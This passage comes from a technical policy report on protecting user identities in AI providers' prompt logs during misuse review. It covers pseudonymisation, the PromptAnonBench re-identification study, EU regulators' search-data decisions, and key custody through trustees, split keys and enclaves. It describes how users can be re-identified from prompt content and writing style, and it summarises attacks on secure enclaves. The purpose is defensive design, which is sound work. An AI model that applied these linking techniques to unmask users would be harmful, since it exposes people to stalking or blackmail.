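The loop's own verdicts were unreliable. The local model passed 70 of 160 synthetic requests, but two stronger models could still recover 43% to 49% of the hidden values from those 70 texts. Hu and colleagues found that 159 of the 160 treated texts still contained sensitive values word for word, about three each, because the software had replaced one mention and missed the repeats. A plain search-and-replace for every listed value reduced the stronger models' recovery rate to zero. Hu and colleagues now require this scrub before any text leaves the device, followed by a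 test in which strong cloud models try to recover the hidden values from the scrubbed text. That test already discloses the text to an outside provider, so a failed result can only prevent further processing.

That is a strong argument for ending with the crude step when processing a prompt log. If the vault contains Jonas Wirth's name, software can search the finished text for "Jonas" and "Wirth" with almost no computation. The scrub can't remove values that the extraction step missed, which in DR-SL was about 5% of them. The zero also excludes cases where someone works out a hidden value from the surrounding details.

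The full loop is much too slow to run on every prompt. It took 203 seconds per text on average, so a log of ten million prompts would take one machine about 64 years. A provider could run it on the small share of records that classifiers flag.

### When the replaced detail is the evidence

All these systems hide personal details, but sometimes a personal detail is what makes a request harmful. A request for twenty cruel jokes about a named person is ordinary satire if the person is a head of government, but bullying if she is a girl in the user's class. Replacing the name with [P-1] makes the two requests identical.

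Replacing identities is a bigger problem in phishing cases, because the evidence can be a single letter. Suppose a user asks for a login page for volksbamk-lindau.example, and a real bank uses volksbank-lindau.example. The reviewer needs to see the "m". A placeholder such as [D-1] hides it, and so does a random but realistic domain. Veil-Then-Reveal replaces organisation names with realistic substitutes. In one of its examples, the Boeing Company becomes Lopez-Melton, which is harmless in a question about master's degrees but would hide the target in a request for a fake Boeing invoice.

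Encrypting dates can hide more serious information, such as a child's age. If a user writes that the person he is meeting was born in 2012, Veil-Then-Reveal's default method could change the year to 1946, making the child appear to be a pensioner. It can also change the order of events. In one test prompt, an article from 2014 with an update from 2017 became an article from 1981 with an update from 1909. The system offers an alternative that preserves order and ages by shifting every date in a document, including today's, by the same number of days. But Elmahallawy and colleagues warn that anyone who knows today's real date can work out the shift and recover every other date. Log entries normally carry a timestamp, so this option gives a prompt log little protection.

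Substitutes that preserve type and consistency are a partial remedy. The reviewer can see that [P-1] is a person, and the same person in all four of Petra's requests, but not how that person relates to anyone or anything else. Labels like the one suggested earlier for server addresses can supply some of this information, if software checks the original text before the replacement.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Consistent token, such as [P-1] | Realistic substitute | Label that would help |
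|---|---|---|---|
| Whether several requests concern the same person | Shows it | Shows it | None needed |
| Whether the target is a private person | Hides it | Hides it | "Not a known public figure" |
| Whether a domain imitates a real one | Hides it | Hides it | "One letter away from a bank's domain" |
| Whether someone is a child | Hides it | May suggest an adult | "Under 18" |

For human reviewers, an obvious token is better than a realistic substitute. Realistic names do have advantages, because language models handle fluent text better and a real name that the software missed is harder to spot among them. But a reviewer may take them for real, and an invented phone number may belong to someone unconnected with the case. Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had two people rate how useful treated requests remained for giving advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random values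 of the right type scored 0.18 and placeholders 0.14, so realism added very little. Truthful generalisations, such as an age band in place of an age, scored 0.49. Labels like "under 18" follow the same principle, although nobody in this study was reviewing misuse.

Labels reduce the privacy gained by replacing identities. Ten yes-or-no labels can divide people into 1,024 groups, and in a town of 25,000 the average group would contain about 24 people. The provider should therefore attach only the labels that matter for the suspected kind of misuse. Labels can also be wrong. For example, the software needs a list of bank domains to recognise an imitation, and it will miss imitations of a small bank that isn't on the list.

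Reviewers will still need the original value in some cases, so the vault should store each value separately. A reviewer could then ask to see only what [D-1] stands for, while U-4471 remains a pseudonym. This reveals much less than unmasking the account, unless the domain is the user's own website. To catch this, the software can first compare the value with the account's details and treat any match as a request to unmask the user.

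## Measure how far the remaining text identifies its author

Even if software replaces every name and number in Petra Lang's prompts, someone may still recognise her from what is left. One rare fact can be enough. If she mentions that she won a regional bread prize in 2019, anyone with a search engine can probably find her. Several common facts together can also identify her, as can her writing style. Replacement tools look for names, numbers and addresses, so they leave most of this in the text.

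### Three ordinary facts

Suppose the log includes a rough location for each account, and Petra's district has 80,000 adults. Over a few weeks, her prompts reveal that she is a divorced woman, once worked in a bakery and plays in a brass band. The shares in this table are invented.

| Fact in the treated prompts | Share of the remaining people | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | – | 80,000 |
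| Divorced woman | 1 in 10 | 8,000 |
| Has worked in a bakery | 1 in 100 | 80 |
| Plays in a brass band | 1 in 40 | 2 |

None of these facts looks like an identifier, but together they fit only two people. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, which is rarely quite true. If bakeries mostly employ women, perhaps 1 in 50 of the divorced women has worked in one, and the facts fit four people instead of two. A reviewer who knows the area could probably still pick out Petra. Five unrelated facts that are each true of one adult in ten would also be enough, and an account can easily reveal five such facts in 60 days under one pseudonym.

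Writing style can also identify an author, but only if the reader has another text by the same person to compare it with. People are fairly consistent in how they punctuate, abbreviate and misspell, and they return to the same subjects. Someone who has a few of Petra's earlier prompts under her real name might therefore recognise her later ones even with the name removed.

### What PromptAnonBench measured

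Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, measured how often a model provider can link real prompts sent anonymously to the user who wrote them. Their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, tests anonymising proxies, which are services that pass on a user's prompt without revealing who sent it. The provider, acting as the attacker, has a user's older conversations under her own account and tries to work out which of the new, anonymous conversations are also hers.

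The prompts came from SWE-Chat, a collection of software developers' sessions with coding agents, and WildChat, a collection of general conversations with OpenAI's models. The people who compiled these collections had already removed the personal details they could detect. Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the SWE-Chat prompts.

The researchers sorted the conversations by date and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. The attacker knew who had written some or all of the earlier ones. An embedding model from Google turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists. In the simplest version of the attack, software finds the known conversation closest to an anonymous one and attributes both to the same author. If no known conversation is close enough, it labels the author a stranger.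 It needs that option because many of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations on record.

| | SWE-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the collection | 146 | 25,357 |
| Conversations | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Median length of a conversation (user's words only) | 58 words | 45 words |
| Anonymous users whom the attacker already knew | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Share of them identified at least once | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
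| Share identified by random guessing | 5% at most | 1% at most |

The number of candidate authors varied with how much history the attacker had, but was at most the number of users in the collection. The success rates are for a false acceptance rate of 10%, meaning the attack wrongly matched one stranger in ten to a known user. If 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers were using a proxy, the attack would correctly identify about 100 people at the WildChat rate and wrongly match about 100 strangers. A provider could not fairly suspend anyone for misuse on that basis, but a stalker or blackmailer might find it accurate enough.

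The SWE-Chat rate is higher partly because there were fewer people to choose from and each had about four times as many conversations. Developers also probably return to the same project for months. With about 30 people in the test, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. The WildChat result is the better guide to a general chatbot, but a provider's log could contain millions of accounts, and more candidates make the attack harder.

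The attack worked less well when the known conversations were several months old. Extra history did not always help, because it also added candidates. On WildChat, a much simpler method that counts four-character sequences could match or slightly beat the embeddings when the attacker tolerated few false matches. Spelling and phrasing therefore seem to identify people to some extent even without a sophisticated model.

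Pham and colleagues also tested whether software could group anonymous conversations by author. They scored each grouping from 0 to 1, where a high score requires that most conversations in a group have the same author and that most of an author's conversations are in the same group. The software scored about 0.4 to 0.6 before any defences were applied, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups. This weakens the case for short-lived pseudonyms. If a provider gave Petra a new one for every session, someone with a copy of the log could still link some of her sessions through the text.

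### Why rewriting the prompts hardly helped

Two of the defences tested rewrite the prompts. StyleRemix makes each prompt more formal and puts it in the active voice. A scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous inference service, uses a language model to replace names, organisations and places with placeholders, and removes emoji, signatures and catchphrases. The scrubber does much the same as the tools a provider would use on its log. Neither defence meaningfully reduced the share of users the attack identified.

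One likely reason is that an embedding mostly captures what a text is about, which both tools are meant to preserve. A language model that compared scrubbed conversations with the originals rated them about 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the content. If Petra asks about trackers, protection orders and brass band rehearsals, the rewritten text still covers all three.

The other reason is that one correct match is enough to identify a user, so small chances add up across conversations, as they do with missed names. If the attack has a 5% chance of linking any one conversation to its author, it has a 64% chance of linking at least one of twenty, if the attempts are independent. A defence that halves the chance for each conversation only lowers the 64% to 40%.

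Pham and colleagues tried two more drastic methods. Their own defence, PromptEmbAd, adds a message at the end of a conversation so that the embedding model represents the conversation as being about something else, such as beekeeping. It disrupted the grouping of conversations more than the other defences did but hardly changed how many users the attack identified. An attacker who knows about the added message can also look for it. The other method, DP-MLM, replaces words at random to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. Even at the weak setting they used, the text was unintelligible, and the attack still identified about 40% to 50% of the SWE-Chat users.

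This is a serious problem for misuse review, because reviewers need the meaning of the prompts, which is a large part of what identifies the writer. Better rewriting of the prompts is unlikely to solve it. A provider can reduce the risk more by limiting how many conversations a reviewer sees under one pseudonym and by keeping other text by the same people away from reviewers.

### How a reviewer differs from this attacker

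The attacker in PromptAnonBench has the named histories of many possible authors and software to compare them in bulk. A reviewer on a locked-down workstation should have neither, so the attacker's success rates do not estimate how often reviewers would recognise users.

In other respects, a reviewer is better placed than the attacker to identify Petra. The log already links her conversations through U-4471, whereas the attacker had to match each one separately. A reviewer may also have local knowledge of Lindau, which the benchmark did not test.

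Over time, reviewers can also collect prompts whose author they know by name. Suppose the provider unmasks U-4471 in June and the reviewers learn that she is Petra. When she gets a new pseudonym in August, anyone who still has the June prompts can compare them with the new ones, which is essentially the attack in the study. The provider should therefore keep the files of unmasked cases away from the people who do masked review.

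Reviewers may also see more than the prompt. Using leaked internal documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to 404 Media, Cox's publication, that sensitive details can still get through. The contractors were reviewing quality, not monitoring for abuse, and the acknowledgement doesn't establish how often such details get through.

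Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, relied on the same reporting and described a "user memories summary" above the prompt that sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where in the world they may live. If that is right, contractors received facts like those in the brass band example next to a prompt that software had filtered. According to Constantin, OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A provider has to test everything on the reviewer's screen, including any summary shown with the treated text.

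### How the EDPB treated distinctive search queries

EU regulators have already had to assess a rather similar log, the Google search data that Alphabet must share with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. The European Commission's plan for sharing this data also covered AI chatbots that can search. Talus sent the EDPB's comments on the plan in May 2026.

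Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it before any transfer. The EDPB also asked whether recipients could train AI models on the data. Talus noted that including chatbots would probably affect which means of re-identification were reasonably likely to be used. In the letter, the EDPB favours reducing most of the risk by changing the data and using contracts to address the rest.

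The Commission adopted its order in July. Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, reports that it deletes timestamps and allows only three device types, as the EDPB had asked, but published accounts of the order do not mention added noise. According to Rijo, Google must also withhold searches containing words that fewer than 50 people have used, and it shares a record only if at least 1,000 signed-in users have the same region, device type and language. Google's own sharing programme previously required at least 30 signed-in users worldwide to have made the same query within 13 months, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Anonymizing Search* (2026). Google has appealed against the order, which it says would make it share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's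 DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

Peter Craddock, a data lawyer in Brussels, objects that the EDPB holds the Commission to a looser standard than the one its July guidelines set for everyone else. According to Rijo, Craddock thinks the dispute is over whose data Alphabet has to anonymise and how much protection data need before they stop being personal.

Craddock's objection is stronger on whose data needs anonymising. In its letter, the EDPB asks for anonymisation only for the person who made the search, but under the guidelines a dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. In the EDPB's defence, it does not call the other people's data anonymous, and it makes Alphabet and each recipient responsible for that data.

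The conflict over which measures are sufficient is smaller than it looks, because the guidelines also allow contracts to complement technical measures. The letter gives contracts some weight because a binding Commission order would impose their terms. In *Anonymisation, Two Ways*, digidata also sees a tension between the two approaches, but reads the guidelines as allowing contracts to support changes to the data, not replace them.

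A provider of a prompt log can't rely on the more lenient reading, because no such order backs its contracts with reviewers. It also can't copy the numerical limits unchanged, because misuse reviewers often need the kind of rare text that rival search engines can do without. A 50-person rule would remove "volksbamk-lindau", and the evidence with it, from the phishing request described earlier. The rule could still work as a default. Software could hide words that fewer than 50 accounts have used, unless a classifier marks them as relevant, and reveal a hidden word when a reviewer gives a reason.

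### Attack the log before relying on it

The search data dispute included an attempt to break the anonymisation before anyone used it. The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan* describes a warning from Sergei Vassilvitskii, a scientist at Google, that someone could break the Commission's proposed method in less than two hours. Google had an obvious interest in the result, but that does not make the attack wrong. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* questions such claims. The point in its title is fair, because a record can be unique without anyone being able to link it to a person. A useful test therefore counts correct links to people, and someone outside the team that built the treatment should run it.

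For a prompt log, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose the attackers. They should include a reviewer who sees only the treated records, a former reviewer who remembers unmasked cases, and a thief with a web search and an AI agent. Each needs a separate result.
2. Build the test set. Pick accounts at random and add some that are likely to be easy targets, such as those with long histories or an unusual language. Put their most recent 60 days through the real treatment and give them new pseudonyms. Give the attacker older conversations with names attached for most of the accounts, but not all, so that the test can also catch false matches.
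3. Attack the treated records. Search for leftover names first, then compare embeddings and four-character sequences. After that, ask a language model and someone who knows the region to find the author from the facts. Use volunteers' prompts for any test that searches the web, because the search terms would disclose a real user's details.
4. Record the result for each account, not each prompt. Note the number of candidates, the correct and false matches, the time and cost, and which models the attacker used.
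5. Compare the success rate with a limit chosen before the test. If the log fails, change the design and test it again, and check that reviewers still reach the same decisions.
6. Repeat the test on a schedule, and whenever a much better model appears or the reviewers' screen gets a new field.

If an attack fails on all *n* accounts in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A provider therefore needs to test about 300 accounts with no successes to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

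The law does not set a numerical limit on the re-identification rate, so a provider could choose one by calculating how many people it would expose. In a log of a million accounts, a rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 identifiable users. An average can also hide the people at greatest risk, so the provider should examine every successful attack and apply stronger protection to similar accounts.

If the log fails, showing reviewers fewer conversations at once is probably the most promising change. With the 5% chance used earlier, an attacker with three conversations would make at least one link 14% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty. A reviewer could start with the flagged conversation and open others from the same account only if the decision depends on them, as it does in Petra's case.

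The EDPB wants controllers to document how they test supposedly anonymous data and keep the records. It also considers regular reassessment good practice, because the likelihood of re-identification usually rises over time. This guidance concerns anonymisation, but the same reasoning applies to a pseudonymised log.

Pham and colleagues found in early experiments that asking language models to re-rank the candidate matches cost more and did not improve the results. A provider should not expect this to stay true for long. Deleting prompts after 30 days limits how long the provider's own copy is exposed to better attacks, but a thief can keep a stolen copy and try again with each new model.

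## Choose a key holder: the provider, an independent party or a split key

However well the provider treats the text, someone with the re-identification key can turn U-4471 back into petra.lang@example.com at once. The provider could leave that key with a separate unit of its own, give it to an independent trustee, or split it between several parties who must act together. It could also lock the key in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't normally read. (Business customers can also hold keys themselves, under schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.)

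No provider of a cloud language model has publicly described using any of these four arrangements for the identities in its prompt log, so the comparison below is mostly inference from their use elsewhere.

| Key holder | Who can unmask someone alone | What a court order reaches | What one dishonest insider can do | How fast an urgent case moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit inside the provider | The unit, and in practice any executive who can overrule it | Log, key and accounts, with one order to the provider | Look people up until a limit or an alarm stops it | Minutes, if someone is on call |
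| Independent trustee | The trustee, once it has the record | The key at the trustee, the log at the provider | At the provider, nothing without the trustee; at the trustee, unmask any record it receives | Minutes to days, depending on the contract |
| Any two of three holders | Nobody | Identities, if orders reach two holders | Nothing without an accomplice at a second holder | As fast as the second holder responds |
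| Attested software in an enclave | Nobody by design, but in effect whoever can approve new software | Whatever the software can release | Little remotely, but possibly everything with physical access to the machine | Seconds after approval, unless the machine is down |

### Separate making pseudonyms from reversing them

The provider's servers have to turn Petra Lang's account into U-4471 every time she sends a prompt. If they use a keyed hash, anyone who can run it over the customer list can find her. Giving the key to an outsider is pointless unless the provider first separates the job of creating pseudonyms from the job of reversing them.

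One way is to have a hardware security module compute the pseudonyms and reject everything except live requests. The servers also encrypt Petra's account number with a public key and store the result next to U-4471. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, so the private key is the re-identification key. The servers never need it, because encrypting takes only the public key.

They don't need it to suspend an account either. A reviewer puts U-4471 on a block list. When Petra next logs in, the module computes her pseudonym, and the servers find it on the list and refuse her request or show her a warning.

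This makes outside custody much more practical. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 average about 63,000 a day, far too many for an outside body to handle one by one. Its reports to NCMEC that come from hash matching need no unmasking, and the rest average about 14 a day, which a small office could manage.

None of this stops a provider that intends to cheat. Its servers receive Petra's credential and her prompt together, so it could secretly record who U-4471 is. Outside custody protects users from curious employees, thieves and managers who change their minds after giving the key away. To catch a provider that cheats from the start, someone has to audit its servers or verify the software they run.

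### A separate unit inside the provider

Giving the key to a unit inside the provider is the cheapest arrangement, because the unit already works for the provider. It is probably also the fastest, because one on-call employee can re-identify a user at any hour. The unit should report to someone who isn't judged on how many abusers the company catches, and the system should log every lookup in a record the unit can't edit.

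The separation is weak because it is company policy, which the company can change. If a newspaper reports that the provider missed a dangerous user, its executives may tell the unit to approve every request for a while, and users would have no way of knowing.

### An independent trustee

Medical research has used trustees for years because it has a similar problem. Von Braunmuhl (2019) explains in slides about the German federal printing company Bundesdruckerei that researchers should work without patients' names but may need to contact a patient or doctor with a question. An intermediary therefore has to be able to reconnect the names with the research data.

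The EDPB gives an example with four separate roles. A board approves research projects, and a data centre gives the researchers pseudonymised data inside a secure system. Only a trust centre can match the pseudonyms to patients. If the researchers need raw data for a quality check, or discover a risk that patients should know about, the trust centre reverses the pseudonyms and the hospital that supplied the data contacts the patients.

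Several German bodies do this kind of work. The Robert Koch Institute, the country's public health institute, runs a trust centre for the national register of medical implants (*VIG Trusted Third Party for Implant Register and Health Data*, 2022). Bundesdruckerei acts as trustee for data on HIV patients from 15 clinics and for Honic, a private company with a health research platform. The Medizininformatik-Initiative, a German medical research network, has two requirements that also apply to misuse review: its trusted third party must be able to re-identify patients, and identifiers must stay the same across repeated transmissions (*Pseudonymization*).

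The same division of roles would work well for prompt review. If a reviewer wanted to warn Petra, the trustee would decrypt her account number and pass the message to the provider's accounts department, which already knows who she is, as the hospital knows its patients. Honic's use of a trustee suggests that a private company can buy this service.

Three things carry over less well.

- **Separation.** Medical researchers start without the patients' names, and the trustee keeps it that way. The provider is both the hospital and the research institute, so it has Petra's name from the beginning.
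- **Independence.** The Robert Koch Institute lists a law behind each of its trust centre's tasks. A trustee for prompts would have only a contract with the provider, which pays its fees and could replace it. The contract should at least make the trustee publish its refusals and should prevent the provider from ending the arrangement without notice.
- **Speed.** A question about an implant can usually wait until Monday, but a threat to Jonas Wirth may not. The trustee would need staff on call at night, with a fixed response time.

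Using a trustee slows a court that wants a user's identity, but doesn't necessarily make the identity harder to get. If the contract lets the provider demand an identity in certain cases, a court could order the provider to use that right. If the trustee is in another country and decides for itself whether to reveal an identity, the court may need help from that country's authorities. Needing their help protects users from an abusive order but also delays a justified one.

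### Splitting the key, with small numbers

Threshold secret sharing divides a key so that a fixed number of holders can use it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. A simple two-of-three version uses the numbers 0 to 100 and starts again at 0 after 100, so 115 becomes 14.

Suppose the key is 40. Software picks a random number, 25, and adds it to the key once to make the first holder's share, twice for the second holder's and three times for the third's.

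- The provider gets 40 + 25 = 65.
- The trustee gets 40 + 50 = 90.
- A third body, perhaps a consumer organisation, gets 40 + 75 = 115, which becomes 14.

The software then erases the 40 and the 25. The three shares are points on a straight line, and the key is the line's value at zero. Any two shares determine the line, so any two holders can recover the key. The provider and the trustee compute 2 × 65 − 90 = 40. The trustee and the third body compute 3 × 90 − 2 × 14 = 242, then subtract 101 twice to get 40.

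A single share gives no information about the key. The provider's 65 fits a key of 40 with a random number of 25 just as well as a key of 41 with a random number of 24, and so on for all 101 possible keys.

Once the key is rebuilt to unmask Petra, whoever holds it could also unmask every other account in the log until the key expires. Joint decryption avoids this. Suppose Petra's account number is 12, and the log stores it as 31, which is 12 plus a mask of 19. The mask is the key times 3 (40 × 3 = 120, which becomes 19), and the log stores the 3 openly beside the record.

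To unmask her, the provider multiplies its share by 3 and gets 195, which becomes 94. The trustee multiplies its own share by 3 and gets 270, which becomes 68. They combine the results as 2 × 94 − 68 = 120, which becomes 19. Subtracting 19 from 31 gives account 12. Neither of them has seen the other's share or assembled the key. The results are no use for any record with a different multiplier.

(In this toy version, anyone could divide 94 by 3 and find the provider's share. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can practically undo.)

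Joint decryption therefore lets each holder judge, log and refuse every case separately. The holders can also create the key jointly, so no machine ever has all of it. The methods are well studied, but official standards are at an early stage. The American standards agency NIST (2026) issued a call for threshold schemes in January to collect public reference material, and scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October. A provider that wanted joint decryption now would have to choose and audit a method itself.

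Splitting the key among three holders, so that any two can unlock it together, can make the system both safer and more available. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance in a given year of employing someone who would abuse its access. With a single holder the risk is 1%, but the chance that at least two of three have such a person is about 0.03%. If each holder answers within an hour 95% of the time, at least two of the three will do so 99.3% of the time. Both results assume that the holders fail independently, which they won't if all three run the same software on the same cloud, or if two of them approve whatever the provider sends.

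### How an enclave proves which program it runs

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, could hold the whole key and release an identity only when a request carries the required approvals. People outside the enclave need evidence that it runs the program that checks those approvals. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server chips provide this evidence for a protected virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). With a key release step added, the process looks like this.

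1. A separate security processor on the chip takes a fingerprint of the program as the machine starts. Changing one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. The security processor signs a report containing the fingerprint. Its signing key comes from a secret that AMD built into the chip during manufacture.
3. A verifier somewhere else checks the signature against AMD's certificates, which establishes that a genuine chip produced the report. This whole exchange is called remote attestation.
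4. The verifier compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If it matches, the verifier sends the re-identification key, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.
5. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operator's administrators can't read the key while the program uses it.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the same kind of release for the keys to AI models, and warns that sensitive uses may still need source review or an outside audit. This is because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that the chip will correctly report the fingerprint of a program even if the program has a backdoor.

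A key holder also needs an attestation report that covers the applications running on the machine, because a genuine chip gives no protection if it runs the wrong program. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation, and this is the highest. The lowest covers only the processor and its security hardware.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI began testing enclaves with a small group of business customers in November 2026. These enclaves protect prompts while the model answers them. OpenAI has not described using one to guard a re-identification key, and the test doesn't cover users like Petra.

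### Attacks and updates that weaken the guarantee

**Physical access.** Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the enclaves of all three big chipmakers. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and must also take over the operating system kernel. The attack takes about three minutes. SC Media reports that it can extract the keys that sign attestations, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix it.

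The chipmakers can reply that they never promised their designs would withstand this. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD does not trust the cloud company as an operator but does trust it not to tamper with the hardware. That assumption is awkward here because the provider may own the machine meant to keep the key from it. Running the enclave in another company's data centre would be better. *TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a related approach, in which an organisation vouches for the machine.

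**Forged reports.** Attestation reports include the version of the chip's internal software so that a verifier can reject old, insecure versions. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, bypassed this check on the first generation of AMD chips with the technology. Without touching the hardware, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which let them forge a valid report for any version. A verifier should therefore not send the key to any chip of that generation.

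**Flaws in the program** have caused the clearest failures in practice. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines two companies that run language models in enclaves. At Phala, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers used an administrative function with no password to run their own code inside the enclave between 6 and 8 November. Volunteer reviewers had noticed in August that the function had no password, but they missed the flaws that made this dangerous. Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these companies use.

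A program that holds a re-identification key should be easier to get right than one that serves a language model, because it needs far less code. It has to check approvals, decrypt an account number and write a log entry, so an outside auditor could plausibly read all of the code.

Every software update changes the fingerprint, so someone has to add the new one to the approved list. If the provider can do this alone, it can approve a version that reveals every identity, and so it effectively holds the key. Changes to the list should therefore require an outsider's approval, and the provider should publish each version. *OpenPcc* (2026) shows that a system on commercially available hardware can keep tamper-proof logs of its software.

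A public waiting period would give outsiders time to read a new version, but it would also delay urgent repairs. A seven-day wait would have left NEAR AI's flaw open throughout the attack. A compromise would let the provider switch the enclave off immediately but require the outsider's approval to replace its program. Unmasking would then stop until the outsider approved the repair, so the provider would need another route for emergencies. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this kind of technology, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

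### Combining a split key with protected hardware

A large provider would probably do best to combine automated pseudonymisation with a split decryption key. The security module or an enclave makes the pseudonyms, since this has to run constantly and needs no human involvement. The provider's key unit, a trustee and a third body each hold a share of the private key, and any two of them can jointly decrypt one account number. An attacker who breaks into the enclave could still run the pseudonym function over a stolen customer list, but could not decrypt the account numbers in the log.

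In an emergency, the provider's unit can act with whichever outside holder answers first. The provider should not keep a complete spare key, because that would turn a split key into an in-house one. Leaving a spare share with a notary is less risky.

This would be expensive for a small provider with only a few serious cases a year. A separate in-house unit with a strict daily limit and an outside auditor would give users much of the benefit, as long as the provider doesn't advertise it as independent custody.

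### Objections from the key escrow debates

Key escrow means leaving a copy of a decryption key with someone who will give the authorities access. When government agencies proposed requiring it in the 1990s, eleven well-known computer scientists and cryptographers objected. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) sets out the technical risks and costs. All eleven later wrote *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues) with four others, opposing a new round of proposals and calling such requirements "mandating insecurity".

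The escrow proposals would have opened messages that only the sender and recipient could read, whereas a provider can already read Petra's prompts and look up her account. Moving the key to someone else reduces the provider's access. But this answers the critics only for logs that the provider would keep anyway. If a provider used its trustee as a reason to start storing prompts it used to delete, it would create new access, and the critics' objections would apply in full.

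**Concentration of risk.** A trustee that served five providers would be an obvious target for criminals and intelligence services. A lookup table would be especially dangerous because it would amount to a customer list for all five. The encrypted account numbers described above remove the need for a table. A thief would then have to steal both the private key from the trustee and the log from the provider. Separate keys for each provider and period would limit what one theft exposed. These measures protect fairly well against theft, but less well against an intelligence service that can patiently attack both the trustee and the provider.

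A service that can restore identities is likely to attract requests beyond its original purpose. A prompt trustee might first handle requests about threats to life and later receive requests about copyright or about an employee who leaked a document. The Robert Koch Institute's trust centre has expanded from the implant register to work on electronic patient records and genome sequencing. Each of its new tasks rests on a public law, whereas two companies can change a contract between them without anyone outside noticing.

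One idea from the escrow debate is to make access too expensive for mass use. Asecuritysite's *Keys Under The Mat* (2018) puts the cost of breaking a deliberately weakened key at between $1,000 and $1 million, after an initial investment of at least $150 million. It also estimates that 15 years of progress in computing would reduce a $1 million cost to $1,000. At $1,000 each, unmasking a million accounts would cost $1 billion, but any government could easily afford to unmask one journalist's source.

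A quota would also prevent mass unmasking, without weakening any encryption. If the holders refuse to decrypt more than 20 account numbers a day, they can unmask at most 1,200 people in the 60 days before a key changes. Like a high price, a quota does not prevent the abuse of a single case. To prevent that, the holders have to examine the reasons for each request, and at least one of them must be willing to lose the provider's business by refusing.

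**Compelled access.** A court can order any holder to use its key or key share. If a program in an enclave holds the key, a court could order the people who approve re-identification requests to approve one. Whether it could also make the provider write new software and the outsider approve it would depend on the country. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post about enclave-based services, claims that nobody can use a subpoena to obtain users' queries from them. That may be true of text that the software never releases, but a program that holds a re-identification key is designed to release identities.

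Splitting the key among holders in two or three countries would make a secret or abusive order harder to enforce. It could also obstruct a legitimate order, for instance if the police needed to know who was threatening Jonas. The holders should therefore agree in advance which country's orders they will follow and how quickly.

Deleting keys on schedule is more dependable, because no court can compel anyone to use a key that no longer exists. A court could still order the holders to preserve the current key, so deletion gives less protection to people using the service when the order arrives than to people whose records have already expired.

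## Leave records or keys with the customer: the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes of 2026

Business customers can hold the stored prompts, the encryption keys or both. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a scheme of this kind in 2026, in which the provider's software still checks for misuse but the provider's staff don't read the text. Neither scheme replaces names with pseudonyms, so anyone who can open a record sees the original text.

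Those people mostly work for the customer. Suppose Petra Lang now works for an insurer with 3,000 employees. She types her question about Jonas Wirth's phone into the office assistant, which the insurer built on the provider's model. If the insurer has joined one of these schemes, her colleagues are the ones who may read about her marriage.

### What Private Safety Processing stores, and where

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 for business customers who want to keep ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that a broader rollout and a technical white paper would follow in September. OpenAI began the rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by Convective, an AI consultancy. OpenAI now refers customers to an implementation guide, "ZDR with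 Private Safety Processing", and to the "Private Safety Processing technical whitepaper".

Convective summarises the guide's storage rules, and OpenAI's announcement describes the alerts. Put together, the scheme would work roughly like this at the insurer.

1. Petra sends her prompt and the model answers. OpenAI's classifiers check the exchange, as they do for any ZDR customer.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.
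3. The system writes the encrypted record to the insurer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The insurer must set up the storage so that it doesn't delete the record sooner.
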